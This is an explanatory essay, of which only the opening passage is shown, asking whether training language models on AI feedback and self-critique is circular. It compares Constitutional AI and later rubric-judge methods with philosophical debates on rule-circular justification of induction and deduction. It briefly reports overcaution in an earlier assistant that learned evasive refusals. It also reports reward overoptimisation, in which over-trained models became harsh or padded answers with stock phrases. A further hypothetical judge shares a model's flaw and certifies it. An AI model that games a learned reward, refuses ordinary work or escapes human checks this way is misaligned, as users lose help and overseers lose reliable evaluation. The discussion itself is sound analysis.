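# Rule-circularity and premise-circularity in AI feedback and self-critique training

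## How does a model learn from AI feedback, and why is this called circular?

In AI feedback, developers train a language model on a language model's judgments instead of human ratings. The judging model may be a larger system, an earlier version of the model being trained, or that same model. In a related practice called self-critique, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and developers then train on the rewrites. The AI company Anthropic combined the two in December 2022 in a method it called Constitutional AI, and several developers now build their models partly this way.

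This approach can be criticized as circular. If a model's answer counts as good because a model approved it, one can ask what the approval is worth. Philosophers have studied similar circularity in arguments, such as attempts to use reasoning to show that reasoning is trustworthy, and they do not reject all of it equally. Few defend arguments that assume their own conclusion, but quite a few defend arguments that use a method to support that same method. Which kind AI feedback resembles depends a good deal on how the training works.

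### Pretraining, reward and human feedback

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment) in a text. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights (internal numbers) after each prediction to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because on the web the text after a question is often another question.

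Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect good answers and train the model to predict them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and some procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers with a high reward more probable. A short program can compute the reward for an arithmetic problem, but nobody has written one that computes it for tact or harm.

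Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with people. Paid raters, usually called crowdworkers, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the preference model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score *s*. In the usual formulation, the difference between two scores fixes the odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

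P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of about 1.39 means odds of four to one. The preference model can score answers that no rater has seen, and its score serves as the reward. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observed in *Constitutional AI* that the reward in RLHF therefore already comes from a model. People influence it indirectly, through the tens of thousands of comparisons used to train the preference model.

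### Constitutional AI as Anthropic published it in 2022

Bai and colleagues set out to train an assistant for one quality, harmlessness, without human comparisons. Human labels are slow to collect, and developers have to collect them again when they change the goal. The researchers also wanted people to be able to read the training principles on a page, since nobody can summarize tens of thousands of private choices. Anthropic's earlier assistant had also become evasive because crowdworkers rewarded stock refusals. The researchers replaced the harmlessness labels with a "constitution" of short instructions about harm, 16 for each of the method's two phases. They started from an assistant trained only on human ratings of helpfulness, which would help with nearly anything.

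Suppose that a user asks this assistant how to read their partner's text messages without the partner noticing.

The supervised phase begins with the assistant's compliant answer, which recommends an app that copies the partner's messages and suggests a good time to install it. The researchers' script then adds a fixed request to identify how the last answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The assistant writes a critique, perhaps that covert monitoring invades the partner's privacy and may be a crime. A second fixed request asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the assistant now advises against secretly reading the partner's messages and suggests talking about the worry behind the question. The rewrite has the same form as an ordinary answer, so the script can repeat the cycle with another randomly chosen principle. Bai and colleagues ran the cycle four times for each prompt.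 They then paired the original requests with the rewrites, leaving out the critiques, and added ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. They used this data to fine-tune a plain pretrained model, not the assistant that had written the critiques.

Of the 182,831 prompts, people had written 42,496 while trying to provoke earlier models into bad behaviour, and a model generated the rest.

The critiques were often poor. In one published sample, the user asks for advice on stealing from a grocery store, and by the fourth round the assistant is criticising its own answer as too intense for young children, although no one has mentioned children. The rewrites were still generally less harmful, and most of the improvement came in the first round. For large models, asking for a critique made no noticeable difference. This suggests that the improvement came mostly from the instruction to rewrite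 and little from the critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the reinforcement phase, the newly fine-tuned model answers the question about the messages twice. Answer A refuses and scolds, while answer B explains why reading them secretly is a bad idea and offers a way to raise the subject. A judge, which the paper calls the feedback model, receives one text containing the conversation, a principle, both answers and the words "The answer is:". One of the principles asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers read the probabilities the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word. They rescale these to sum to one, so 0.18 and 0.72 become 0.2 and 0.8.

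A preference model then learns from these figures as it would from human choices. To match a verdict of 0.8, it has to score B higher than A by the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.39. Bai and colleagues trained their preference model on 182,831 such AI comparisons about harm, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. In the last step, the fine-tuned model answers all the earlier prompts and nearly a million more that a model had generated. The preference model scores each answer, and training adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights to make answers like B more likely. The judge is no longer used at this stage, so its verdicts affect this step only through the preference model.

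In one variant, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, and its probabilities then came out close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these verdicts drifted into extreme responses, so the researchers limited every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6. A probability of 0.98 for answer B, for example, would enter the training as 0.6. This reduces B's score lead over the other answer, which the preference model has to learn, from about 3.9 to about 0.4.

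In the supervised phase, the model judged its own answers, since the same assistant wrote the answer, the critique and the rewrite. In the reinforcement phase, the judge was usually a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant. Bai and colleagues call it an independent model, and it was a separate network from the one in training. But both came from Anthropic's own series of pretrained models, so they had probably learned many of the same errors in pretraining.

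People checked the judge model before training and the finished models afterwards. The researchers wrote 438 pairs of answers, decided which answer in each pair was better, and found that large models reasoning step by step came close to the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. After training, crowdworkers talked with the finished models and, at a given level of helpfulness, found those trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an engaged answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The older human labels came from raters who had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion.

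With too much training, the models became harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers on difficult subjects. Bai and colleagues recognised this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a score stops measuring what it was meant to measure when someone optimises it hard enough.

### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

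That pipeline is no longer used, but models still write training data and rank answers. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude helps to produce training data from the document. Claude writes conversations to which the constitution might apply and answers that follow it, and it also ranks alternative answers. Anthropic can then train later Claude models on this material. The rankings correspond to the judge's choices in 2022. Anthropic traces these techniques back to 2023 and says its approach has changed significantly since. It gives no proportions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reward comes from Claude's rankings and how much from human ones.

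The constitution has changed too, from a list of separate principles to a long text that gives reasons. Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote most of it. According to the acknowledgements in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), several Claude models commented on the drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. The document also envisages later editions with contributions from the model being trained on it. In 2022 a model applied a standard that people had written, but models now also have some part in writing the standard.

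Models also write training material other than answers to users. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. A language model had written both to resemble ordinary pretraining text. The models trained on them behaved more as the company intended, and the effect lasted through later reinforcement learning.

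Other developers describe judges that apply a rubric, a checklist of criteria for one task, instead of a general constitution like Anthropic's. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes this approach for a system that writes research reports. A strong model scores sample reports against rubrics and explains its scores. A cheaper judge learns from those scores and then becomes the system's main source of reward. Strong models agreed less often with one another and with human experts when a report had "partially satisfied" a criterion, so the developers abolished partial credit.

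The evidence about Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, is second-hand. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), includes its model Kimi K2 among those whose developers used explicit criteria both to produce training data and to optimise the model. The survey also notes that a judge can either label pairs of answers from which a reward model learns, as in 2022, or give the reward directly during training. There is less evidence about OpenAI. A trade news item, Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude*, mentions that OpenAI's comparable document is part of the training data for GPT-5, but that would not show that any judge applies it.

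AI feedback is appealing partly because it is cheap. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, scored answers against about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt, and its scores served as the reward. Fifty training steps cost about $12 in judging fees. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30. The 30 comes from the best of ten checkpoints, and the average training score peaked in the third of five rounds and then fell.

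The model that gives the feedback can also be the one being trained. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces work from AI feedback to "self-rewarding" schemes, in which a model generates its own rewards, and "meta-rewarding" schemes, in which it also judges its own judgments. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model in training does the research for its own rubrics, so each round of training changes the model that writes the next round's criteria.

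*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) tested how much an outside judge adds. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote a rubric for each part of a task and scored its own work by it. After training on those scores, it succeeded in 72.26% of tasks on average. When Kimi, a far larger outside model, wrote the rubrics and did the scoring instead, the average was 73.10%, a difference no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. Training the small model's rubric-writing against verified outcomes, meaning attempts already known to have succeeded or failed, helped somewhat more and raised the average to 74.84%.

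### Where people enter the loop

None of these systems runs without people. Their contributions come at different points, and some are easy to overlook.

- Pretraining text. A judge can apply the word "harmful" only because it has learned from text how people use the word. This holds even for a judge that never sees a human rating. The text is no longer purely human, however. For Claude Opus 5, a model of July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) names synthetic data from other models beside public web pages and other datasets.
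- Principles, rubrics and examples. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they admit was an ad hoc way, and thought that a larger group of stakeholders should redo the work. They also wrote sample critiques, rewrites and verdicts by hand to show the models the format. In specialised fields the human share can be larger. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out about medical judges, patient records and professional standards determine what such a judge learns to value.
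- Ratings. The abstract of the 2022 paper calls the list of principles the only human oversight, which is true of harmlessness but not of helpfulness, where 135,296 human comparisons went into the preference model. Human rating has not disappeared since. Anthropic still engages crowdworkers to choose between answers, to evaluate safety and to attack its models with hostile prompts.
- Audits. Most tests of Claude Opus 5 took place inside the company, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also examined it. For two later models Anthropic reported in September 2026 that tests by METR, an outside evaluator, were consistent with one of its own risk assessments. On a separate point, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, the company moved its estimate from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. Models take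 part in the auditing as well. The system card for Opus 5 covers an automated audit of the model's behaviour and has a section with Claude's own review of the alignment assessment.

### The charge of circularity

Although the training uses so much human material, it is called circular because only a model checks the model's judgments. Suppose the judge in the example of the partner's messages wrongly rates secret monitoring as acceptable whenever the user sounds worried. It will then prefer the answer that helps with the monitoring. The preference model will learn that preference, and reinforcement learning will make such answers more common. If the developers then ask the same judge to grade the finished model, it will give an excellent grade, because it shares the model's mistake. If the finished model goes on to judge its successor, it will pass the mistake on.

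Anthropic has acknowledged the underlying danger more than once. Bai and colleagues thought AI supervision might work for systems that exceed human ability, but only if the supervisor's capability keeps pace and it stays aligned with the intended goals. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not properly observed. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping Claude open to human correction, namely that training may leave a model with flawed values it is unaware of. Such a model could apply its principles sincerely and still rank the wrong answer first.

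The charge of circularity fits some uses of AI feedback better than others. The evidence for the 2022 models was that crowdworkers preferred them to older models, when they could have chosen otherwise. The charge would fit better if the researchers had relied on high scores from their own AI judge. Bai and colleagues write that their method "bootstraps" the assistant's ability to follow instructions, but they mean only that it puts an existing skill to a new use. Philosophers use "bootstrapping" for the mistake of concluding that a source is reliable by checking its outputs only against themselves.

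Philosophers distinguish several kinds of circular reasoning. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is already among its premises, as when someone argues that a newspaper never prints falsehoods because everything in it is true. An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference, a pattern for getting from premises to a conclusion, to conclude that the same rule is reliable. For example, a farmer who expects whatever has worked so far to keep working might argue that this habit will keep working because it has worked so far. The philosopher William Alston called an argument epistemically circular if it supports the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source, as when a man concludes that his memory is good because he remembers many times when it was right.

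The farmer trusts the habit when inferring the future from the past, and the man with the good memory trusts his memory when accepting the evidence, but neither lists the conclusion as a premise. Hardly anyone would defend the argument about the newspaper, but philosophers still disagree about the other two.

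## Can a rule of inference be used to justify itself?

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Farmers rely on it when they expect what has worked so far to keep working, and science relies on it too. Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about whether anything justifies induction, and much of their writing on rule-circular arguments comes from that dispute.

### Hume's problem

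Suppose someone draws balls from an urn and finds that every black one tastes of licorice. Most people would expect the remaining black balls to taste of licorice too. The philosopher Wesley Salmon uses this example in *The Problem of Induction* to explain a difficulty that David Hume raised in 1739.

The observations do not rule out that someone has dropped a tasteless black marble into the urn. A valid deduction would rule it out, because its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. But that is only because the conclusion adds nothing to what the premises contain, and a statement about the remaining balls goes beyond any list of balls already drawn. One could add a premise, for instance that balls of the same colour in this urn always have the same flavour, or more generally that nature is uniform. That premise needs support too. The obvious support is that nature has been uniform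 so far, but to conclude from this that it will stay uniform is to use induction again, which Hume described as "evidently going in a circle".

The difficulty applies to scientific theories as well as to simple counting. As Salmon points out, even the most elaborate theory goes beyond the evidence for it. Anyone who defends the step from evidence to theory must use either a deductive argument, which cannot reach the conclusion, or an inductive one, which takes induction for granted.

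### Black's self-supporting argument

Most philosophers thought that Hume had closed off any inductive defence of induction. In 1958 Max Black argued that he had not. Black started from a rule, which can be called R:

*From "most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B", infer "the next A will probably be B".*

A use of the rule is successful if it leads from true premises to a true conclusion. Black then applied R to its own record:

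- Premise: In most of the examined uses of R with true premises, in a wide variety of conditions, R has been successful.
- Conclusion: In the next use of R with true premises, R will probably be successful.

To see that R permits this step, let the As be uses of R with true premises and let B mean "successful". The premise is then "most As examined have been B" and the conclusion is "the next A will probably be B", so the reasoner has used R to reach a conclusion about R.

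The argument's only premise is a claim about the past. It implies nothing about the next use of R, so someone who suspected that R was about to stop working could still accept it. This distinguishes the argument from the usual fallacy. Salmon recalls that for about two thousand years mathematicians offered proofs of Euclid's fifth postulate, a statement about parallel lines, from the other four. The proofs failed because each relied on an assumption equivalent to the fifth postulate, so anyone who doubted the postulate had the same reason to doubt the assumption.

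R. B. Braithwaite distinguished premise-circularity from rule-circularity in 1953. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls premise-circularity vicious because a conclusion cannot be a reason for itself, then asks whether rule-circularity is vicious too.

Accepting a sentence that states a rule is different from being prepared to use the rule. The distinction between premise-circularity and rule-circularity is therefore a real one, even though one could write the rule down as an extra premise and make the argument premise-circular. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a Tortoise, the Tortoise accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*", but declines to accept *q*. Achilles persuades it to accept a further premise, "if *p*, and if *p* then *q*, then *q*", but it still declines to accept *q*. Achilles can add such premises for ever. If every argument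 had to include its own rule among its premises, nobody could ever finish one. Black left R out of the premises for the same reason that everyone leaves rules out.

Black meant this argument for people who already consider R fairly good. He did not present it as an answer to Hume, and Salmon, who rejected it as a justification of induction, credits him with saying so clearly. Black thought that induction as a whole needed no justification and that anyone who doubted all of it at once would end in hopeless scepticism. An inductive rule can be better or worse, unlike a deductive one, which is valid or invalid. Someone who expected R to succeed seven times in ten might find nine successes in ten in its record and trust it more from then on. The record could also turn out worse than expected. In his encyclopedia entry *Induction* (1967), Black still valued this kind of self-correction and thought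 that people could use it to work out where a rule applies and how far to trust it. But he conceded that inductive support for induction "does not go to the roots of the philosophical perplexity".

### Does the reasoner have to trust the rule beforehand?

Peter Achinstein argued in 1962, and again in *Circularity and Induction* (1963), that Black's argument is circular even though R is not among its premises. Franz Huber gives a simple reason for thinking so in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*. An inductive argument for induction has to be strong, and presumably the only standard by which it is strong is the principle of induction itself. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore assumes that induction usually leads from true premises to true conclusions, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Adding a second inductive principle would not help much. If the two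 principles support each other, the circle is only larger, and with finitely many principles the chain of support must eventually return to its start.

How much force this has depends on what someone needs in order to draw an inference legitimately. Coburn (1961), in *Braithwaite's Inductive Justification of Induction*, lists five possible conditions that Braithwaite considered. All five require the reasoner to believe the premise, but they differ in what they require concerning the claim that the rule is effective. Two require the reasoner to already reasonably believe this claim. If either is right, nobody can use Black's argument without already having what it was supposed to provide. Two others require the claim to be true but don't require good grounds for believing it, so the reasoner can learn something from the argument. The remaining condition requires only that the reasoner believe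 the rule is effective. That seems too lax, since anyone sufficiently confident in a bad rule would meet it. Coburn thought the whole approach misguided.

James Van Cleve defended the more permissive view in 1984. He was an externalist about justification, meaning he thought a belief could be justified by facts the believer knows nothing about. A small child can recognise its mother's face without any opinion on how reliable its eyesight is, and an externalist would say the child's belief is justified because its eyesight is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* applies the same idea to rules. If R is in fact reliable, a person with a justified belief in Black's premise ends up with a justified belief in Black's conclusion, even without any prior view about R.

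This answers Achinstein's charge only if R is reliable. If R is unreliable, the argument justifies nothing, yet it looks exactly the same to the person using it. Van Cleve's defence shows that the argument could give someone knowledge of R's reliability, but it does not help them find out whether it has done so. The philosopher of science John Norton raises a different objection in *The Problem of Induction* (2020). On his understanding, Hume's problem is about whether some propositions support others, regardless of what anyone believes, so a theory about when beliefs are justified cannot solve it.

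### Nowhere more basic to turn

Other defenders rely less on externalism and point out that a sufficiently basic method can only be defended by using it. The standard example is modus ponens, the rule for inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* cites Michael Dummett, who discussed the justification of deduction in the 1970s, for the point that any attempt to argue for modus ponens has to use it. (Strictly, a logician can avoid modus ponens by working in a system with different rules, but can then be asked to justify those.) If a circular defence is good enough for deduction, it seems unfair to demand more of induction.

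Testing memory involves a similar circularity. Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that people can test the accuracy of memory only if they remember the results. This is closer to Alston's epistemic circularity than to rule-circularity, but Ramsey considered neither vicious.

David Papineau and Stathis Psillos both accepted rule-circular arguments in the 1990s. Psillos was mainly concerned with inference to the best explanation, which is how someone who sees paw prints in the snow concludes that a wolf has passed. He argued that scientists' use of this method is reliable because its reliability best explains the success of science. That argument is itself an inference to the best explanation, so Psillos needed rule-circularity to be tolerable.

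Papineau says that an inductive argument for induction is "not supposed to do very much", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. It will not convert a sceptic, but it does check consistency. People who rely on induction should find that it has done well when they judge its record by their own standards. If they found that it had done badly, their position would be inconsistent, and they could not rule this out before looking.

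Dummett gave another reason to tolerate rule-circularity, at least in justifications of deduction. An argument meant to persuade someone who doubts its conclusion is useless if they have to accept the conclusion first. But people also use arguments to explain why something they already accept is true, and it matters much less if an explanation relies on what it explains. Dummett thought that deduction needs only an explanation, while induction needs persuasion. On this view, the comparison with modus ponens helps induction less than it first seemed to.

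The distinction does not settle every case. Mancini (2024), in *Logical abductivism on abductive logic*, uses it to ask whether inference to the best explanation could select the correct theory of inference to the best explanation. He answers that this would work only if people already had a justification for that kind of inference, which he thinks they do not yet have.

### The counter-inductivist

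Salmon's best-known objection is that such arguments could also support crystal gazing. A crystal gazer who is asked whether crystal gazing is a good way of making predictions could look into the ball and report that it will work well from now on. If a scientist points to its past failures, the crystal gazer can reply that the scientist is judging crystal gazing by science, and that it would be just as fair to judge science by the ball, which shows that science is about to make a run of bad predictions.

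This could seem like a joke at the expense of crystal gazing, which is hardly a rule of inference at all. Salmon therefore constructed a precise rival to R. The counter-inductive rule, which can be called C, is:

*From "most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been non-B", infer "the next A will probably be B".*

Someone who uses C expects patterns to break. If most Italians examined so far have had dark eyes, a user of C predicts that the next one will have light eyes, while a user of R predicts dark eyes.

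Suppose an inductivist and a counter-inductivist have each made 100 predictions, from the same evidence, about whether the next thing would have a certain property. They disagreed every time. The inductivist was right 90 times, and the counter-inductivist was right the other 10.

The inductivist gives Black's argument. Most uses of R have been successful, so by R the next use of R will probably be successful.

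The counter-inductivist also looks at the record. Here the As are uses of C, and B again means "successful". Of the hundred uses, 90 were unsuccessful, so most As examined have been non-B. This is the sort of premise to which C applies, and by C the next A will probably be B, which means that the next use of C will probably be successful.

Both arguments have true premises, and these describe the same history, since every success for R was a failure for C. Each argument follows the rule it is about, and neither lists its conclusion among its premises. But their conclusions conflict, because R and C cannot both be right about the next prediction from the same evidence.

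Further failures would not refute the counter-inductivist. Suppose the next prediction also fails, so that C has now failed 91 times out of 101. The inductivist takes this as another reason to give up C, but the counter-inductivist takes it as another reason to expect success, and will do so for as long as the failures continue. A run of successes would count against C by its own standard. If C had succeeded 90 times out of 100, then by C its next use would probably fail. So C supports itself only while it has a bad record, and R only while it has a good one.

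That difference matters a great deal to anyone who takes a good record as a sign of a good rule, but doing so is inductive reasoning, which the counter-inductivist doesn't use. Salmon concluded that no argument of this form could justify induction from scratch, because the same form can equally be used to defend a rule that nearly everyone considers absurd. Black would have excluded C on the ground that people know independently that it is faulty. Salmon asked what would happen if they didn't know. Ordinary induction may have a fault that nobody has noticed, and if so, Black's argument would sound just as convincing as it does now.

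Papineau accepted that a counter-inductivist could produce a matching argument, but thought this irrelevant because he had never hoped to convince one. This is a fair defence of the consistency check, but passing the check is weak evidence for a rule, because in this example a very bad rule passes too.

Norton instead concludes that circular support is not harmful in itself, and that science is full of harmless circles. On his account, this circle is harmful because it leaves open which rule is right. His remedy is to deny that there are any universal inductive rules, and to say that particular facts about a subject make an inference about it good. An example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* shows the appeal of this view. Someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect to be under 40 on every future birthday, although the pattern has never failed. If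 there is no general rule, nobody has to use it to justify itself. The facts that support an inference need inductive support too, so there are still loops, but Norton thinks that scientists find and repair the harmful ones in their ordinary work. Whether he can do without general rules is disputed.

### The same trouble with deduction

Defenders of induction had cited modus ponens as a respectable rule that can be defended only by using it. Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, used the same comparison to question deduction, arguing that if induction cannot be justified because of circularity, then neither can deduction, and philosophers had been wrong to think it safe.

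Salmon gives a brief example of a bad deductive rule that can be used to support itself. Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of inferring "A" from "if A then B" and "B". For example, someone might know that the street is wet if it has rained, see that the street is wet, and conclude that it has rained, although a street cleaner may have wet it. The rule can be used to argue for its own validity as follows: if affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black; coal is black; so affirming the consequent is valid. Both premises are true, because coal is black and logicians usually count "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false. The conclusion is then drawn by affirming the consequent, the same rule the argument is meant to justify.

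Nobody would offer such an argument seriously, since coal has nothing to do with logic. Haack named the fallacious rule "modus morons" and compared it with modus ponens in a more natural setting. A logician usually defends modus ponens by arguing from the definition of "if", as follows.

1. Suppose that "if A then B" is true and that A is true.
2. By the definition of "if", whenever both of these are true, B is true.
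3. So B is true.

The last step uses modus ponens to infer "B is true" from "if both are true, then B is true" and "both are true". A believer in modus morons can also start from the definition.

1. Suppose that "if A then B" is true and that B is true.
2. Because B is true, the following holds: if "if A then B" is true, then B is true.
3. By the definition of "if", line 2 holds if A is true.
4. So A is true.

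Lines 2 and 3 are both correct. The mistake is in the last step, which infers "A is true" from "line 2 holds if A is true" and "line 2 holds". But this step is an instance of modus morons, so someone who accepts that rule will see no mistake. The defense of each rule uses that rule at the crucial point.

Dummett's distinction between explaining and persuading does not obviously help. If a circular explanation is acceptable for a rule that people already believe in, then people who believed in modus morons could give an equally acceptable one for their rule. Critics of Haack argued that modus ponens is the better rule. She replied some forty years later, in *The Grounds of Logic*, that she had never imagined otherwise, and that this was why she had given the other rule such a silly name. Her point was that something other than the circular argument must make modus ponens better.

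### Innocent until proven guilty

The most common answer to these examples is that people have good reasons to reject counter-induction and modus morons but no comparable reasons to reject induction and modus ponens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalizes this into the "Fair-Treatment Principle", which holds that a way of forming beliefs is innocent until proven guilty, and that people may use it in a rule-circular argument unless they have a specific reason to doubt its reliability. The rationale is that justification has to begin somewhere, and people can begin only from the beliefs and methods they already have. It would therefore be pointless to ask them to suspend all of these until each had passed a test.

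The principle gives the intended result for Salmon's example because counter-induction has mostly led to false conclusions, which is a specific reason to doubt it. A general worry that any method might fail does not count as a specific doubt. The principle also explains why the crystal gazer's main problem was the record of bad predictions, and why using the ball to evaluate itself was secondary.

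But the principle relies on induction to decide what counts as a doubt. A long series of failures is a reason to distrust counter-induction only if past failures are a guide to future ones, and the counter-inductivist denies this. By the counter-inductivist's standards, induction's long record of success is a reason to expect it to fail. The principle therefore cannot settle the dispute neutrally. It allows people who already reason inductively to continue, and they may well be right, but they have not shown this to anyone who disagrees.

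The absence of doubts can also mean that nobody has looked. Salmon's question about affirming the consequent raises this problem. A society in which no one had noticed the fallacy would have had no specific doubt about the rule, so the principle would have let people use the rule to defend itself. A new method also has no recorded failures. The encyclopedia's answer is that people value their basic rules partly because those rules have tended to produce true beliefs. That is a sensible thing to care about, but it is a claim about a track record, which goes well beyond an absence of doubts. The presumption of innocence seems much more plausible for methods that people have long used in situations where mistakes would have come to light.

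A further concession is that a rule-circular argument cannot answer a specific reason to doubt the rule. Suppose that the farmer has always planted in the first week of April, because this has always worked, and then learns that the river that waters the fields has been diverted. The farmer cannot answer this news by pointing to past successes, because the news is a reason to think that they are no longer much of a guide to future harvests. The farmer has to look at the fields, or ask someone who has measured the water since the diversion. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* says that an argument that depends on a source of belief cannot remove a reason to think that the source is unreliable. Such arguments are therefore available only to people who have no specific doubts, who need them least.

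This makes the dispute less abstract than it was when Hume started it. If the fair-treatment principle is right, whether someone may use a rule to support itself depends on what else they know about the rule, so the form of the argument alone cannot settle the question.

### The sheet of paper

In the 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether he should trust his own brain. He proposes to treat this like any other difficult factual question, by examining how well his brain works in practice and on what kinds of problem. He has to use his brain to do this, but he can still examine it critically. For example, he finds that human brains evolved on the savanna and not for doing mathematics, which is a specific reason to distrust them in mathematics. He distinguishes this kind of self-examination from an assumption that people refuse to examine.

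He contrasts it with a sheet of paper that makes two claims. One is that everything on the sheet is true, and the other is that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If it were reasonable to believe the sheet because of what is written on it, a person could discover the mass of a helium atom without any contact with helium. Even if the second claim were right, it would be a coincidence, because nothing about helium influenced what somebody wrote on the paper.

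In Yudkowsky's terms, the sheet lacks a causal story, which is an account of how the process that produced a belief could have made the belief correspond to the facts. He thinks the human tendency to expect stable patterns to continue has such a story. Natural selection would have quickly removed animals whose brains expected every pattern to reverse, because they would have walked off cliffs and eaten what had poisoned them before. The story explains how the tendency could be reliable, but does not guarantee that it is.

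An earlier example in the same essay shows why the process matters. Someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If every proportion of red balls was equally likely when the urn was filled, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. In this second urn, each white ball drawn makes another white one less likely, so the counter-inductivist's habit of expecting a reversal is correct. The nine draws are the same in both cases, so a person has to know something about how the urn was filled to know which way to reason.

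The demand for a causal story is stricter than the fair-treatment principle because it requires some positive support for a method, not just an absence of complaints. It rules out the argument that a newspaper is trustworthy because everything in it is true. It also counts against counter-induction. In Yudkowsky's telling, its adherents defend it by saying "Because it's never worked for us before!", but they have no account of how it would lead them to the truth in a world where most patterns persist.

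The appeal to natural selection does not escape Hume's circle, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it does, because people know about natural selection by reasoning inductively from fossils and living animals. A counter-inductivist would draw different conclusions from the same fossils. Yudkowsky replies that no argument can convince a listener with no way of reasoning, such as a rock, and that it is better to use one's best methods on a question than to avoid them for fear of looking circular. This policy is reasonable, but a counter-inductivist could adopt the same policy.

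In a follow-up, *My Kind of Reflection*, he adds two qualifications. First, agreement with oneself is not evidence of truth. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will five copies of an invented map. Second, induction can help answer whether induction works, but "because induction works" does not explain why it works. He also admits that he has not worked out exactly how his kind of reflection differs from ordinary circular reasoning. In the original essay he had already noted the risk that someone could hold up a scrap of paper reading "Trust me" and call that reflection too.

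Yudkowsky uses scripture to show how he would tell the difference in practice. Some people believe that the Bible is the word of God because the Bible says so. He allows that this would deserve attention if the book had set out the periodic table centuries before chemists did and had been right about everything else people could check, because those independently confirmed successes would support its statement about its own origin. Without them, he points out, any reason to doubt the book is an equal reason to doubt its statement about itself.

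## Can a faculty's own outputs show that it is reliable?

Black's argument for induction began with the premise that the rule had mostly worked in the past. Somebody had to see and remember the results, so anyone who uses the argument relies on eyesight and memory as well as on induction. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought the most basic question about knowledge was whether people are right to trust such faculties, and he did not think they could answer it by consulting the faculties themselves. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he compared this to asking a man whether he is honest, which would not settle the matter because a liar would also say yes.

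Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, took up Reid's question and gave a more hopeful answer.

### The track-record argument

Alston calls a source of belief reliable if it would generally produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it. Eyesight can be reliable in this sense even if it would fail in a world run by a deceiving demon.

The simplest way to support the reliability of sense perception is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many are true, but checking them also requires sense perception. Suppose a woman looks out of her kitchen window and believes that there is a goldfinch outside. Alston can look for himself, ask a neighbour to look, or use a camera, but each check requires someone to look at the bird or the photograph. He also imagines an ecology so advanced that it could work out where a goldfinch must be, much as astronomers located Neptune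 before anyone had seen it. But scientists could develop such a theory only from observations, and they would need more observations to apply it to that window on that day.

Less direct arguments for a faculty's reliability also depend on that faculty. People who rely on their senses can predict and control much of what happens around them, and independent observers usually agree. Both facts seem like good evidence that the senses are reliable, but people have to look to see whether a prediction came true and listen to learn whether others agree.

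Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He finds it plausible that sense perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but he does not claim to have proved it. He has not ruled out that a proof from pure reason, like the one Descartes attempted in the *Meditations*, might succeed.

Written out, the track-record argument for sense perception looks like this:

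- At one time, someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch outside, and there was a goldfinch outside.
- At another time, someone formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree ahead, and there was a tree ahead.
- (Many more reports follow, and 97% of the beliefs in the sample turn out to be true.)
- So sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

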